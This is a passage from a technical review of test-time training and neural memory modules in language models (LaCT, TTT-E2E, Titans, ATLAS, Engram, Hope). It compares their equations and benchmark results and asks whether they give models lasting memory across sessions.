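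Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, found that such layers often used less than 5% of a graphics chip's capacity. Their method, LaCT, updates the fast weights only once per large chunk of text (2,048 or 4,096 tokens in its language models). This raised chip use to as much as 70%, and the time saved allowed a bigger memory, with fast weights making up as much as 40% of a model's weights, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. The memory ignores the order of tokens within a chunk and can't use the current chunk until it ends, so LaCT adds ordinary attention over a short window of recent text. LaCT also replaces the squared error with the simpler loss $-f(k) \cdot v$, which rewards outputs that point in the same direction as the value.

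Zhang and colleagues trained LaCT language models with 760 million and 3 billion weights, on 40 and 60 billion tokens. The models predicted the later parts of long texts better than two recurrent designs with the same attention window, and were better at retrieving facts from those texts. Large chunks alone were not enough. With a linear memory no bigger than that of one of the recurrent designs, LaCT did worse than that design on language. It did better only with a larger, nonlinear memory and a more sophisticated update rule.

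### Training on the next token

TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues published in December 2025, drops the keys and values from the inner loss and uses the same objective as pretraining. The model predicts each next token as it reads, measures the prediction loss at the end of the whole network, and takes a gradient step on that loss about every 1,000 tokens. These steps change only the fast weights, which are in the MLP layers of the last quarter of the network's blocks. MLP layers process each token separately and hold much of what a model knows, so each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays frozen to protect the knowledge from pretraining. Attention covers the latest 8,000 tokens.

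In models with 760 million weights, window attention alone gave a loss of 2.827. Adding a key-value memory like LaCT's lowered it to 2.818, and TTT-E2E lowered it to 2.805. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. In these, TTT-E2E kept a steady lead over full attention in average loss as texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while two recurrent designs did worse relative to full attention. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, training it on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most of their pretraining, took 3.4 times as long.

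Most of TTT-E2E's lead over the full-attention model came from the early part of each text, and the lead existed even before the first gradient step. Until then the two models perform the same calculation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a fixed model's weights have to suit every passage that might follow, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the present one, because later steps will adapt them. If so, part of the advantage comes from better starting weights and not from anything the model has stored about the text.

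The difference between predicting well and remembering is clearest in tests of exact retrieval. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. The table gives the share of correct answers and the share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers.

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Window attention only | TTT-E2E | Share of text inside the window |
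|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E scored no better than window attention without test-time training, and both scores closely follow the chance that the passkey lay inside the window, so the fast weights seem to have added nothing to exact recall. On harder targets at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 0.86 for a hidden number and 0.64 for a long random identifier, while TTT-E2E scored 0.05 and 0.03. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that look irrelevant. They compare the model to a person who has forgotten the first words of a lecture but kept the intuition. The lower loss is consistent with that comparison, but a user who corrects a date needs the model to remember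 that exact detail.

### Fast weights in released models

Developers had to train all these models from scratch with the inner loop in place. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, removed this requirement by using weights that released models already have, namely the last matrix of an MLP layer. The matrix starts at its pretrained value and changes after each chunk of text:

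$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, \hat{V}^\top Z$$

The rows of $Z$ are the layer's internal activations, which serve as keys, and the rows of $\hat{V}$ are the values to store.

In-Place TTT also changes what the memory stores. In TTT layers and LaCT, the value comes from the same token as the key, while In-Place TTT uses information about the tokens that follow. If a document contains "founded 1916" and "founded" appears again later, a memory that stored the current token would return "founded", which does not help the model predict what comes next, but one that stored the following token would return "1916".

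The researchers tested In-Place TTT on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, after training it further on about 35 billion tokens. A control model had the same further training but no fast weights. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding and combining facts in long texts, In-Place TTT scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for the control, and 77.0% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens, the control was slightly ahead. In-Place TTT also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score at 64,000 tokens from 67.9% to 70.6%. An existing technique that rescales how the model encodes the positions of tokens raised the same model's score to 81.3% without fast weights, and adding In-Place TTT raised it by a further 1.2 points.

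*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, June 2026) introduced TTT-NTP, which changes the stored value again. Feng and colleagues build that value from several neighbouring tokens, whereas TTT-NTP uses the internal state that the model computes at the next position, after reading the next token. TTT-NTP also replaces the many small updates with one calculation before the model answers. This calculation finds the change to the matrix that best fits up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt together, with a penalty on large changes.

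In the two-weight example, fitting both pairs together leads towards $(2, -2.75)$, where both answers are right, rather than $(0.68, -1.76)$. The difference is large in practice. When Ouyang and colleagues made the change in one step without accounting for overlapping keys, the average RULER score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. With the full calculation, it rose to 59.7%. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, TTT-NTP gained between 2.9 and 4.1 points over the released versions. On 215 questions about real long documents, it raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 31.2%, or about 12 more correct answers.

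Ouyang and colleagues also reran In-Place TTT, and it scored 1.7 to 8.5 points below the released models. This does not refute Feng and colleagues, because the rerun used only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens of further training, and in three of the four models the same training without fast weights also lowered the score by several points. The same training without fast weights is the fairer baseline, and against it In-Place TTT scored 1.8 points higher on one model and 0.4 to 2.0 points lower on the other three. Its benefit may depend on much longer training.

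Later work adjusts the same parts. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes In-Place TTT's updates depend on the query. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets all layers of a network share one memory, where earlier designs gave each layer its own. Sharing raised RULER scores by 2.6 points in a model with 124 million weights and by 2.1 points in one with 760 million. The larger model beat every other fixed-size memory design in the paper's tests and predicted text at least as well as full attention, but it scored only 27.9% on retrieval.

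### What remains after the text ends

These methods discard what they have stored. Cai and colleagues reset the fast weights between sequences, Feng and colleagues reset them at the end of each document, and Ouyang and colleagues restore the original matrix after each test question. A user's correction could enter the fast weights during a session, but the reset would erase it. Such a system therefore fails the yes-or-no test of persistence. This is consistent with the view in *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that most of this evidence concerns adaptation to a stream of text.

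A developer could save the fast weights instead of resetting them. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot learning from its own video stream improved much more without the reset. Their own experiments don't show whether the same would hold for language models. The outer loop prepared the largest TTT-E2E models for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, not for months of unrelated conversations, over which interference would have far more time to build up.

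### The link with linear attention

Whether the inner loop counts as learning is also in dispute, because some forms of it turn out to be an older mechanism under another name. Ordinary attention converts the matches between a query and the keys into percentages. If a layer skips this conversion, its output is

$$\sum_s v_s \,(k_s^\top q) = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)\, q$$

The layer can now keep one matrix instead of a list of tokens, adding $v_s k_s^\top$ to the matrix for each token. This is linear attention, which researchers do not usually describe as training.

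In 2024 Sun and colleagues proved that a linear memory that starts at zero is equivalent to linear attention if every gradient is computed at the starting weights instead of the current ones. A linear memory with LaCT's simpler loss also reduces to linear attention, as *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes. In the two-weight example, linear attention would end at $2 \times (1, 0) - 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, -0.8)$. The first key would return 1.4 and the second 0.2, both wrong. Linear attention adds each new pair regardless of what the memory already returns for that key, and *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that conflicting facts can therefore accumulate when they should replace one another. The squared-error update accounts for what the memory already returns, which is why its second answer was exact.

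Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extended the result to memories with several layers, provided that the last layer is linear and adds no constant. After token $t$ the output is

$$o_t = \phi_{t+1}(q_t)\Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} \phi_i(k_i)^\top g_i(k_i)\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for all the layers before the last one, and $g_i$ is the correction that the gradient step makes at token $i$. The formula has the same form as linear attention, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as the key and $g_i(k_i)$ as the value.

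Liu and colleagues also tested whether LaCT behaves like a store of keys and values. Taking more gradient steps lowered the inner loss but made the model's predictions worse. They then trained a new model in which every inner step increased the inner loss, and it did slightly better than the original, with a perplexity of 16.19 against 16.43. Replacing queries with keys gave 16.18. Reducing the method to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80. The best version, which updated only the memory's last layer, reached 15.93. They conclude that the inner loop mixes information from earlier tokens in a way that the outer loop has learned, rather than memorising pairs and looking them up.

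With LaCT's loss, reversing a step stores $-v$ instead of $v$, and the outer loop can learn to flip the sign of the values in advance, which makes the reversed steps less surprising. The other model in this test, an image classifier, uses the same kind of loss. With a squared error, $g_i$ also depends on what the memory already returns. In the two-weight example, the second step wrote −2.2 instead of −1 because the memory was already returning 1.2. The formula then resembles linear attention, but each step still corrects what the memory returns. Linear attention is also a form of memory, so the equivalence doesn't show that these models store nothing.

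The theorem does show that a change in the weights is weak evidence of learning, because the same arithmetic can be described as a gradient step or as a running sum inside an attention layer. Whether a model has learned something depends on what it can do afterwards. The theorem also applies to Titans, which has a neural memory module, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. It does not cover TTT-E2E, whose inner gradient comes from the next-token loss and passes through several blocks of the network.

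### Problems with a checkable answer

When a program can score the model's answers, test-time training can use those scores, which are a stronger signal than the text itself. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each problem and trained on them by reinforcement learning, in which gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more likely.

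TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), applies reinforcement learning to a single open problem. Its objective favours the best attempts, rather than the average score that ordinary reinforcement learning optimises, because only the best attempt matters for a discovery. It also reuses earlier attempts as starting points, choosing them with a rule, taken from game-playing programs, that balances promising options against little-explored ones. With the same model and amount of compute, it did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, another method that trains at test time.

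According to *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a run takes about 50 gradient steps with 512 attempts at each, or 25,600 in all, and returns the best solution found. The paper notes that this method has not been compared with an unchanged model that makes the same number of attempts and keeps the best one, so it is unclear how much the changing weights contribute. In the paper's own experiments on programming tasks, which gave credit for partial success, one or two gradient steps worked best and further steps made the model worse. The paper suggests that long training helps mainly when successes are rare.

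TTT-Discover shows that changing a model's weights after release can be useful, at least when the model learns from thousands of its own scored attempts at one problem. By contrast, a user who corrects a date provides only one example and no score. Each run is also meant to produce a solution, so the model doesn't have to remember anything when it starts on the next problem.

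## Neural memory modules: Titans and its successors

A fixed-size memory that changes with every token gradually loses its older contents. Titans, a design that Google researchers posted online on 31 December 2024, adds two controls to the inner loop of test-time training to manage this loss. One prolongs the effect of a surprising input, and the other lets old contents fade. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) likens attention to short-term memory, which is exact but covers only recent text, and the new module to long-term memory, which holds a compressed version of earlier text.

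### A write and a read

The module is a small MLP with fast weights $W$. It gets a key, a value and a query from each token $x_t$ in the same way as TTT layers, and it has the same squared-error inner loss $\ell$. The gradient of this loss serves as the measure of surprise, because it is large when the memory returns something far from the right value. The update is

$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = (1-\lambda_t)\, W_{t-1} + S_t$$

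Here $S_t$ is the change written to the memory at token $t$, and $\eta_t$ sets how much the token's own surprise contributes to it. The momentum $\beta_t$ sets how much of the previous change carries over ("past surprise"). The decay $\lambda_t$ is the share of the old memory that the update erases, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The network learns in the outer loop how to compute these three numbers from the token.

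Momentum addresses a weakness of the plain gradient step. The gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory may store the start of an important passage but miss the rest. People tend to remember the whole episode around a surprising moment, and Behrouz and colleagues wanted a similar effect.

The two-weight memory from the test-time training example shows what the controls do. Its first token stored the value 2 under the key $(1, 0)$, so both the memory and the last change are $(2, 0)$. The second token has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value −1. Let $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The memory returns 1.2 for the new key, which is too high by 2.2, and the write is

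$$S = 0.5\,(2, 0) - 2.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32, -1.76)$$

$$w = 0.9\,(2, 0) + S = (1.48, -1.76)$$

A read is an ordinary pass through the memory and changes nothing. With momentum, a later token with query $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets −0.52 and one with query $(1, 0)$ gets 1.48, compared with −1 and 0.68 after the plain gradient step. Momentum has written part of the first pair a second time, which makes recall of the second pair less accurate. This is useful if the two tokens belong to the same episode. If the topic has changed, $\beta$ should be close to 0, and the outer loop can train the network to detect such changes.

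### Memories as extra tokens

The module can replace attention altogether or work alongside it. In the variant that did best on long texts, called memory as a context, the model divides the text into segments. Before it processes a segment $X$, it sends the segment's tokens to the memory as queries and gets back a set of vectors $h$. The attention layer then receives a longer sequence:

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_n \;\|\; h \;\|\; X\,]$$

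The vectors $p_1$ to $p_n$ are learned in ordinary training and stay the same for every text. The retrieved vectors $h$ act as extra tokens that summarise relevant earlier text, and attention can give them much weight or almost none. The model then writes the output of attention, instead of the raw segment, to the memory, so attention also filters what the memory stores. Of the two other variants, one uses a gate to mix the outputs of the memory and window attention, and the other puts a memory layer before the attention layer.

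The memory stays the same size however long the text becomes, but the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that the momentum term takes up as much space as the memory itself. Giving each user's session its own weights also makes it harder to process many users' requests together, which is how companies keep down the cost of running a model. According to the post, Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models.

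### Results on long texts

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on texts of 4,000 tokens. They trained the largest models on 30 billion tokens in total. At that size, a standard transformer averaged 48.7% on eight tests of common sense and simple knowledge, compared with 51.6% for the memory module alone and 52.5% for the memory-as-a-context design.

The differences were much larger when the model had to find an item hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, on the easiest and hardest of the task's three versions. DeltaNet, a recurrent design, also updates its memory by correcting its errors, but that memory is a single matrix with no decay.

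| Model | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory alone | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.4 | 95.2 |

The memory-only model has no attention, so these scores show that fast weights can hold an exact detail for thousands of tokens. By contrast, TTT-E2E's fast weights added nothing to exact recall in Tandon and colleagues' tests. However, the comparison leaves out full attention, which is the strongest method on tasks of this kind.

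BABILong is a harder benchmark that scatters the facts needed for an answer through a very long document. After fine-tuning on it, a small Titans model still scored above 90% at a million tokens and did better than GPT-4. It also beat an 8-billion-weight Llama model, about 70 times its size, that could look up passages in the document. The comparison favours Titans because only the small models were fine-tuned on the benchmark. The paper reports that Titans also works on texts of more than two million tokens.

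When the researchers removed one part at a time, removing the decay hurt prediction most, raising perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0. Removing momentum raised it almost as much, and so did removing a short convolution, a standard component that mixes neighbouring tokens and is unrelated to surprise. On long texts, replacing the MLP with a single matrix did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 92.7% to 85.3%.

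### Changing the loss, the capacity and the update

The same group at Google published two follow-ups within five months. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) introduced Miras, a framework that describes a memory by four choices: its structure, its inner loss, its rule for retaining old content and the algorithm that updates it. Nearly all existing designs, including attention, used one of two inner losses, either the squared error or a simple product of the memory's output and the value. The paper's three new models change the inner loss, the retention rule or both.

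Yaad uses the squared error for small errors but limits the effect of large ones, so that a single outlier token can't distort the memory. With a limit of 0.5, the second token in the example would move the weights only to $(1.7, -0.4)$. The first key would still return 1.7, but the second would return 0.7 instead of −1. This protects against noise, but a user's correction also produces a large error, so this kind of memory would learn it slowly. Moneta cubes errors instead of squaring them and also changes the retention rule. Memora keeps the squared error but requires the weights to stay positive and have a constant sum, so they can't grow out of control.

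In tests on Yaad, removing the retention rule lowered the average score from 54.0 to 50.6, more than any other change. At least by these measures, forgetting was the most valuable part of both Titans and Yaad.

ATLAS, from May 2025, made three changes to Titans itself. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, first replaced the loss on the latest token with a loss on the last $c$ tokens together:

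$$\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i \, \lVert f(\phi(k_i); W) - v_i \rVert^2$$

The network sets each weight $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1 and can drop an irrelevant token by setting its weight to 0. With $c = 1$ this is the old rule. A longer window works like a brief replay, because the memory has to fit several pairs at once.

The function $\phi$ increases capacity. A single-matrix memory can store at most about as many unrelated key-value pairs as there are numbers in the key. ATLAS adds products of these numbers, so a key $(a, b)$ also supplies $a^2$, $ab$ and $b^2$, each with its own weight. With products of up to $p$ numbers, the limit for keys of length $d$ rises from the order of $d$ to the order of $d^p$. The third change replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

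The next table compares models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. None of the memory models in it uses attention. Accuracy is the average over the same eight tests as before, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 18.5 | 52.3 |
| Moneta | 15.5 | 56.5 |
| Yaad | 15.2 | 56.3 |
| Memora | 15.9 | 55.9 |
| Titans, memory alone | 15.6 | 56.8 |
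| ATLAS | 15.0 | 57.6 |

The three Miras models did about as well as Titans, an older model with a conventional loss and retention rule. ATLAS scored 0.8 points higher than Titans. These differences are small enough that training details could explain some of them, especially since the papers took many of the comparison scores from earlier work.

The gain was clearest on extremely long texts. On BABILong, ATLAS and Titans were level up to a million tokens, but at 10 million Titans dropped while ATLAS stayed above 80%. In tests with parts removed, the window and the products each mattered a good deal, but Muon mattered little. Without it, perplexity improved slightly, from 19.97 to 19.65, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

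Behrouz and colleagues also compared ATLAS with full attention, a comparison missing from the Titans retrieval tests. On six tests of recalling information from a given text, a transformer averaged 53.6%, Titans 42.3% and ATLAS 43.7%, so ATLAS closed about an eighth of the gap between Titans and the transformer.

The paper uses the name "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because learning and skills typically don't carry over to a new text once the memory is cleared. By the paper's own account, the module does not provide the persistence that continual learning requires.

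### An independent rebuild

Google did not release code with Titans, and the paper left several details unclear, such as whether the model makes its predictions from the last segment alone or from all of them. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model at Sapienza University of Rome and tried several interpretations of the unclear details. They used sequences of only 128 to 512 items, so they did not test the claims about very long texts.

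The memory did improve results. When the task was to fill in missing words in news articles, removing the memory lowered the F1 score, a measure of correct answers, from 0.043 to 0.040, but this is weak evidence because all the scores were very low. A film recommendation task gave a clearer result. The model ranked films by how likely a person was to watch them next, and the memory raised its score from 0.34 to 0.44, where 1 means the right film always comes first.

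The results gave less support to the claim that Titans beats established models. BERT4Rec, an older recommendation model, scored slightly higher, at 0.45. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute this to the division into segments, which prevents attention from covering the whole sequence. In forecasting the temperatures of power-grid transformers, the rebuilt memory narrowly beat two other models, but its error was 0.487, compared with 0.420 in the original paper. One of those two models also did worse than in the original paper, so the set-up probably explains part of the shortfall.

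Their last experiment is the closest to continual learning. They trained a model on 30% of the news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory keep learning from new articles. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training they slowly fell. One explanation is that the frozen slow weights still produced keys and values suited to the old memory, so the rest of the model could not use what the memory had learned since. This is consistent with the retrieval results, which concern facts within one text. But it suggests that saving a Titans memory between sessions would not by itself produce a model that improves with experience, though the test used one small model.

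### Memories that stay fixed during use

Another line of work also puts a memory inside the model but fills it only during training. In December 2024, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, at Meta, replaced some of a transformer's MLP layers with a lookup in a very large table. Each slot of the table has a key and a value, and both are ordinary trained weights. For each token the layer finds the $k$ slots whose keys best match the query $q$ and returns a blend of their values:

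$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad y = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)\, V_I$$

$K$ and $V$ hold all the keys and values, and $I$ is the set of chosen slots. A technique from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) means the computation grows very little with the size of the table. It builds each key from two halves, so 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves make about a million slots. The layer searches the two short lists and then combines the best matches.

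Berges and colleagues scaled this up to a table with 64 million slots and 128 billion weights. Adding the table to a model with 1.3 billion other weights made it nearly as good at answering factual questions as Llama 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train. The table helped most with facts. Replacing more than about three MLP layers made the model worse, so a table can't do everything those layers do.

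*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, DeepSeek and Peking University, January 2026) presented a still simpler design called Engram. It treats the last few tokens as a phrase, such as "New York City", and uses a fixed formula to convert the phrase into row numbers in a table of trained vectors. Because different phrases can land on the same row, and the same phrase can mean different things, the model compares the retrieved vectors with its current internal state and suppresses them when they don't fit.

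The researchers compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Both had 27 billion weights and used the same amount of computation per token. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. It scored 97.0% on finding several hidden items in a long text, while the mixture-of-experts model scored 84.2%. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that the lookup saves the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. In smaller experiments, the best results came from giving the table 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any one token.

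The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. A table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics chip, slowed the model by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes letting several machines share one table.

Neither design learns anything from its users. The slots and rows are slow weights that stay fixed after release, like the rest of the model. If a museum's founding year is wrong in the table, it stays wrong. These papers are progress in storing facts efficiently, but they count as steps towards continual learning only if a later method uses the tables for updates. The tables may be suitable for that because each input uses only a few slots, so a gradient step on a new fact could leave most of the others unchanged. Lin and colleagues built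 their sparse fine-tuning method on this property.

### Overwriting as well as retaining

A memory that changes during use can fail by keeping information it should have replaced. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) gives the example of a door key that someone puts in a pantry and later moves to a bedroom. Asked thousands of tokens later where the key is, a model should answer "bedroom". Answering "pantry" is as wrong as having no record of the key.

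The squared-error write can replace an old value only if both sentences about the door key produce nearly the same memory key. In the two-weight example, writing the value 5 under $(1, 0)$ with a plain gradient step erases the old 2 exactly. If the second sentence produces the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the memory stores the new location under that key and only partly changes the old location stored under $(1, 0)$. Ordinary next-token training does little to teach the model to produce matching keys, because the text that follows an event can usually be predicted without knowing where a door key was 5,000 tokens earlier.

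Kim and Kothari, who did the work at MIT, therefore changed the outer loop and left the memory's own update rule alone. They generated stories with TextWorld, a program for text-based games that keeps track of where everything is. During further training, the model read a story and then answered questions about facts from much earlier in it. In the main experiments at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the game world lay between a fact and its question. Half of these questions were about facts that had stayed the same and half about facts that had changed. Each question was asked on a temporary copy of the model's state, so neither it nor its answer became part of the story. The training loss combined ordinary prediction with the error on the answers:

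$$L = a\, L_{\text{text}} + b\, L_{\text{answers}}$$

The gradient of the second term passes back through all the memory updates since the fact appeared, so it can adjust the slow weights that determine how the model writes, retains and reads memories.

They tried this on LaCT, on DeltaNet and on RWKV-7, another recurrent design, with 760 million to 1.5 billion weights. The control models trained on the same stories without questions. The table gives percentage scores on BABILong and on finding a single hidden item. RWKV-7 was tested on different, longer texts, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

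| Model | BABILong, stories only | BABILong, with questions | Hidden item, stories only | Hidden item, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | 25.6 | 31.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| DeltaNet | 21.2 | 22.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| RWKV-7 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 68.8 | 75.8 |

Every average rose, although DeltaNet's gain on BABILong is small enough to be chance. The models remained poor at long texts. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet's BABILong score doubled, but only from 4.8% to 9.6%. In further tests at 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet's score rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on following a variable through a series of assignments, but fell from 20.0% to 14.5% on retrieving several values at once.

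The improvement may have come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay. Any such practice teaches a model to give a short answer and stop, which these benchmarks reward. Kim and Kothari got mixed results when they varied the timing of the questions, and they ran each training only once. TextWorld states every change in simple, regular sentences, so it is unclear whether the skill would transfer to ordinary conversation, where a user may revise a fact without repeating the words that introduced it.

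## Nested learning and sleep phases: memory that updates at several speeds

The methods so far add one constantly changing memory to a network that otherwise never changes. In November 2025, the Google group behind Titans proposed adding layers that update at several intermediate rates, such as every thousand or every ten thousand tokens. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea and a model built on it, called Hope. In 2026, members of the group added a "sleep" phase, in which the model stops reading and moves what it has recently learned into weights that were previously switched off.

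### Two update rates

A component's update frequency is the number of times it changes per unit of time. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a transformer has only two frequencies, infinite and zero. They give attention an infinite frequency because it recomputes its result from the full list of keys and values as each token arrives, rather than approaching an answer by gradient steps. The MLP layers have a frequency of zero after release, so new information can only go into attention.

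The brain's electrical rhythms range from less than one cycle per second, in waves associated with consolidating memories, to more than 100, in waves associated with perception. Behrouz and colleagues took this as a reason to look for intermediate update rates in models.

Nested learning is the view that a model is a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each updating at its own rate. On this view, pretraining is the slowest process, and its "context" is the whole training corpus. Momentum is also a process because it stores a summary of past gradients. Test-time training is a form of in-context learning because its results disappear with the context. On this view, today's models lack a way for the fast processes to pass knowledge to the slow ones. Nearly any training procedure fits this description, so the view predicts little by itself, and its value depends on the designs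 it leads to.

### The continuum memory system

The main design is the continuum memory system. It replaces a transformer's MLP layer with a chain of $k$ MLP layers, each of which passes its output to the next:

$$y_t = \text{MLP}_k(\text{MLP}_{k-1}(\cdots \text{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Layer $\ell$ has its own weights $\theta_\ell$ and its own chunk size $C_\ell$. It adds up the gradients over a chunk of $C_\ell$ tokens and applies them together at the end:

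$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \begin{cases} \sum_{t=i-C_\ell+1}^{i} \eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta_\ell; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $i$ is the number of tokens read so far. The frequency of layer $\ell$, $f_\ell = C_{\max} / C_\ell$, is the number of times it updates for each update of the slowest layer. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one layer and no updates.

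Suppose the chain has three layers with chunk sizes of 1,024, 8,192 and 65,536 tokens.

| Component | Tokens between updates | Updates in 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 65,536 |
| Fast layer | 1,024 | 64 |
| Middle layer | 8,192 | 8 |
| Slow layer | 65,536 | 1 |
| Ordinary MLP layer after release | no updates | 0 |

A user corrects the museum's founding year at token 3,000. The fast layer takes in the correction at token 3,072, the middle layer at token 8,192 and the slow layer at token 65,536. By then the fast layer has had 61 further updates, any of which may have overwritten the correction, but the middle layer has had only seven. Behrouz and colleagues expect less forgetting because when new text overwrites something in one layer, a slower layer may still hold it. They add that the knowledge can also return to the faster layer, because training sets the starting weights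 of all the layers together.

The slower layers also dilute what they store. A 20-token correction makes up about 2% of the text used for each update to the fast layer, 0.2% for the middle layer and 0.03% for the slow layer. Surprising tokens produce larger gradients, which partly offsets the dilution. But a slow layer will still mostly absorb patterns that recur throughout the text, and a user may make a correction only once. The chain has no equivalent of the hippocampus, which can replay a single event many times.

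The design adds little computation because most tokens trigger no update and, as in LaCT, the gradients for a whole chunk can be calculated at once.

One version resets a layer to its starting weights when its context ends, but another's update rule has no such reset, so what it learns could outlast a session. If a developer kept the slow layers running from one session to the next, the system would pass the yes-or-no test of persistence. However, the experiments use long texts and short series of tasks, and do not follow a model through separate sessions with a user.

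### Hope: a memory that changes how it learns

In Titans, the contents of the memory change, but slow weights fix the procedure for changing them. Hope replaces most of this fixed procedure with further small memories, which also change as the model reads:

$$k_t = M_k(x_t), \quad v_t = M_v(x_t), \quad \eta_t = M_\eta(x_t), \quad \alpha_t = M_\alpha(x_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much old content stays. Only the query still comes from slow weights. Each memory $M$, including the main one, also produces its own target value, $\hat{v}_t = M(v_t)$. If the memory is a single matrix, its update is

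$$M \leftarrow M\,(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top) - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M; k_t, \hat{v}_t)$$

The last term is the squared-error write from Titans. The term in brackets keeps a share of the old content and removes part of what the memory holds under the current key, making room for the new value.

What the model has read therefore affects how it learns from the next sentence. For example, a contract might define "the Work" as a particular mural. A transformer's first layer gives the word "Work" the same key in every document, apart from the effect of its position, but in Hope, the memory that produces the keys can change after the model reads the definition.

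Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt Titans and found no gain from letting its memory keep learning while the rest of the model was frozen. Hope might do better because its keys and values can change along with the memory, but the Hope experiments do not repeat that test.

The complete model puts the self-modifying memory, which is small and has a complex learning rule, before the continuum memory system, which is large and has a simple one. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the continuum memory system's chain of layers.

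### Hope as a language model

The largest Hope model trained from scratch for the language tests had 1.3 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on eight tests of common sense and simple knowledge, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.4, compared with 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for the transformer. The comparison leaves out ATLAS, the group's previous best model, which averaged 57.6%, 0.4 points below Hope.

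The self-modifying memory seems to account for more of the gain than the chain of layers. Average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.3% when Behrouz and colleagues removed the chain, and to 55.1% when they kept the chain but let slow weights produce the values, as in Titans. These tests use short texts, though, so the slower layers could contribute little.

The chain should matter more on very long texts. After fine-tuning on BABILong, Hope maintained its performance at 10 million tokens, as ATLAS had before it. Without fine-tuning, all the small models in the comparison can do much worse.

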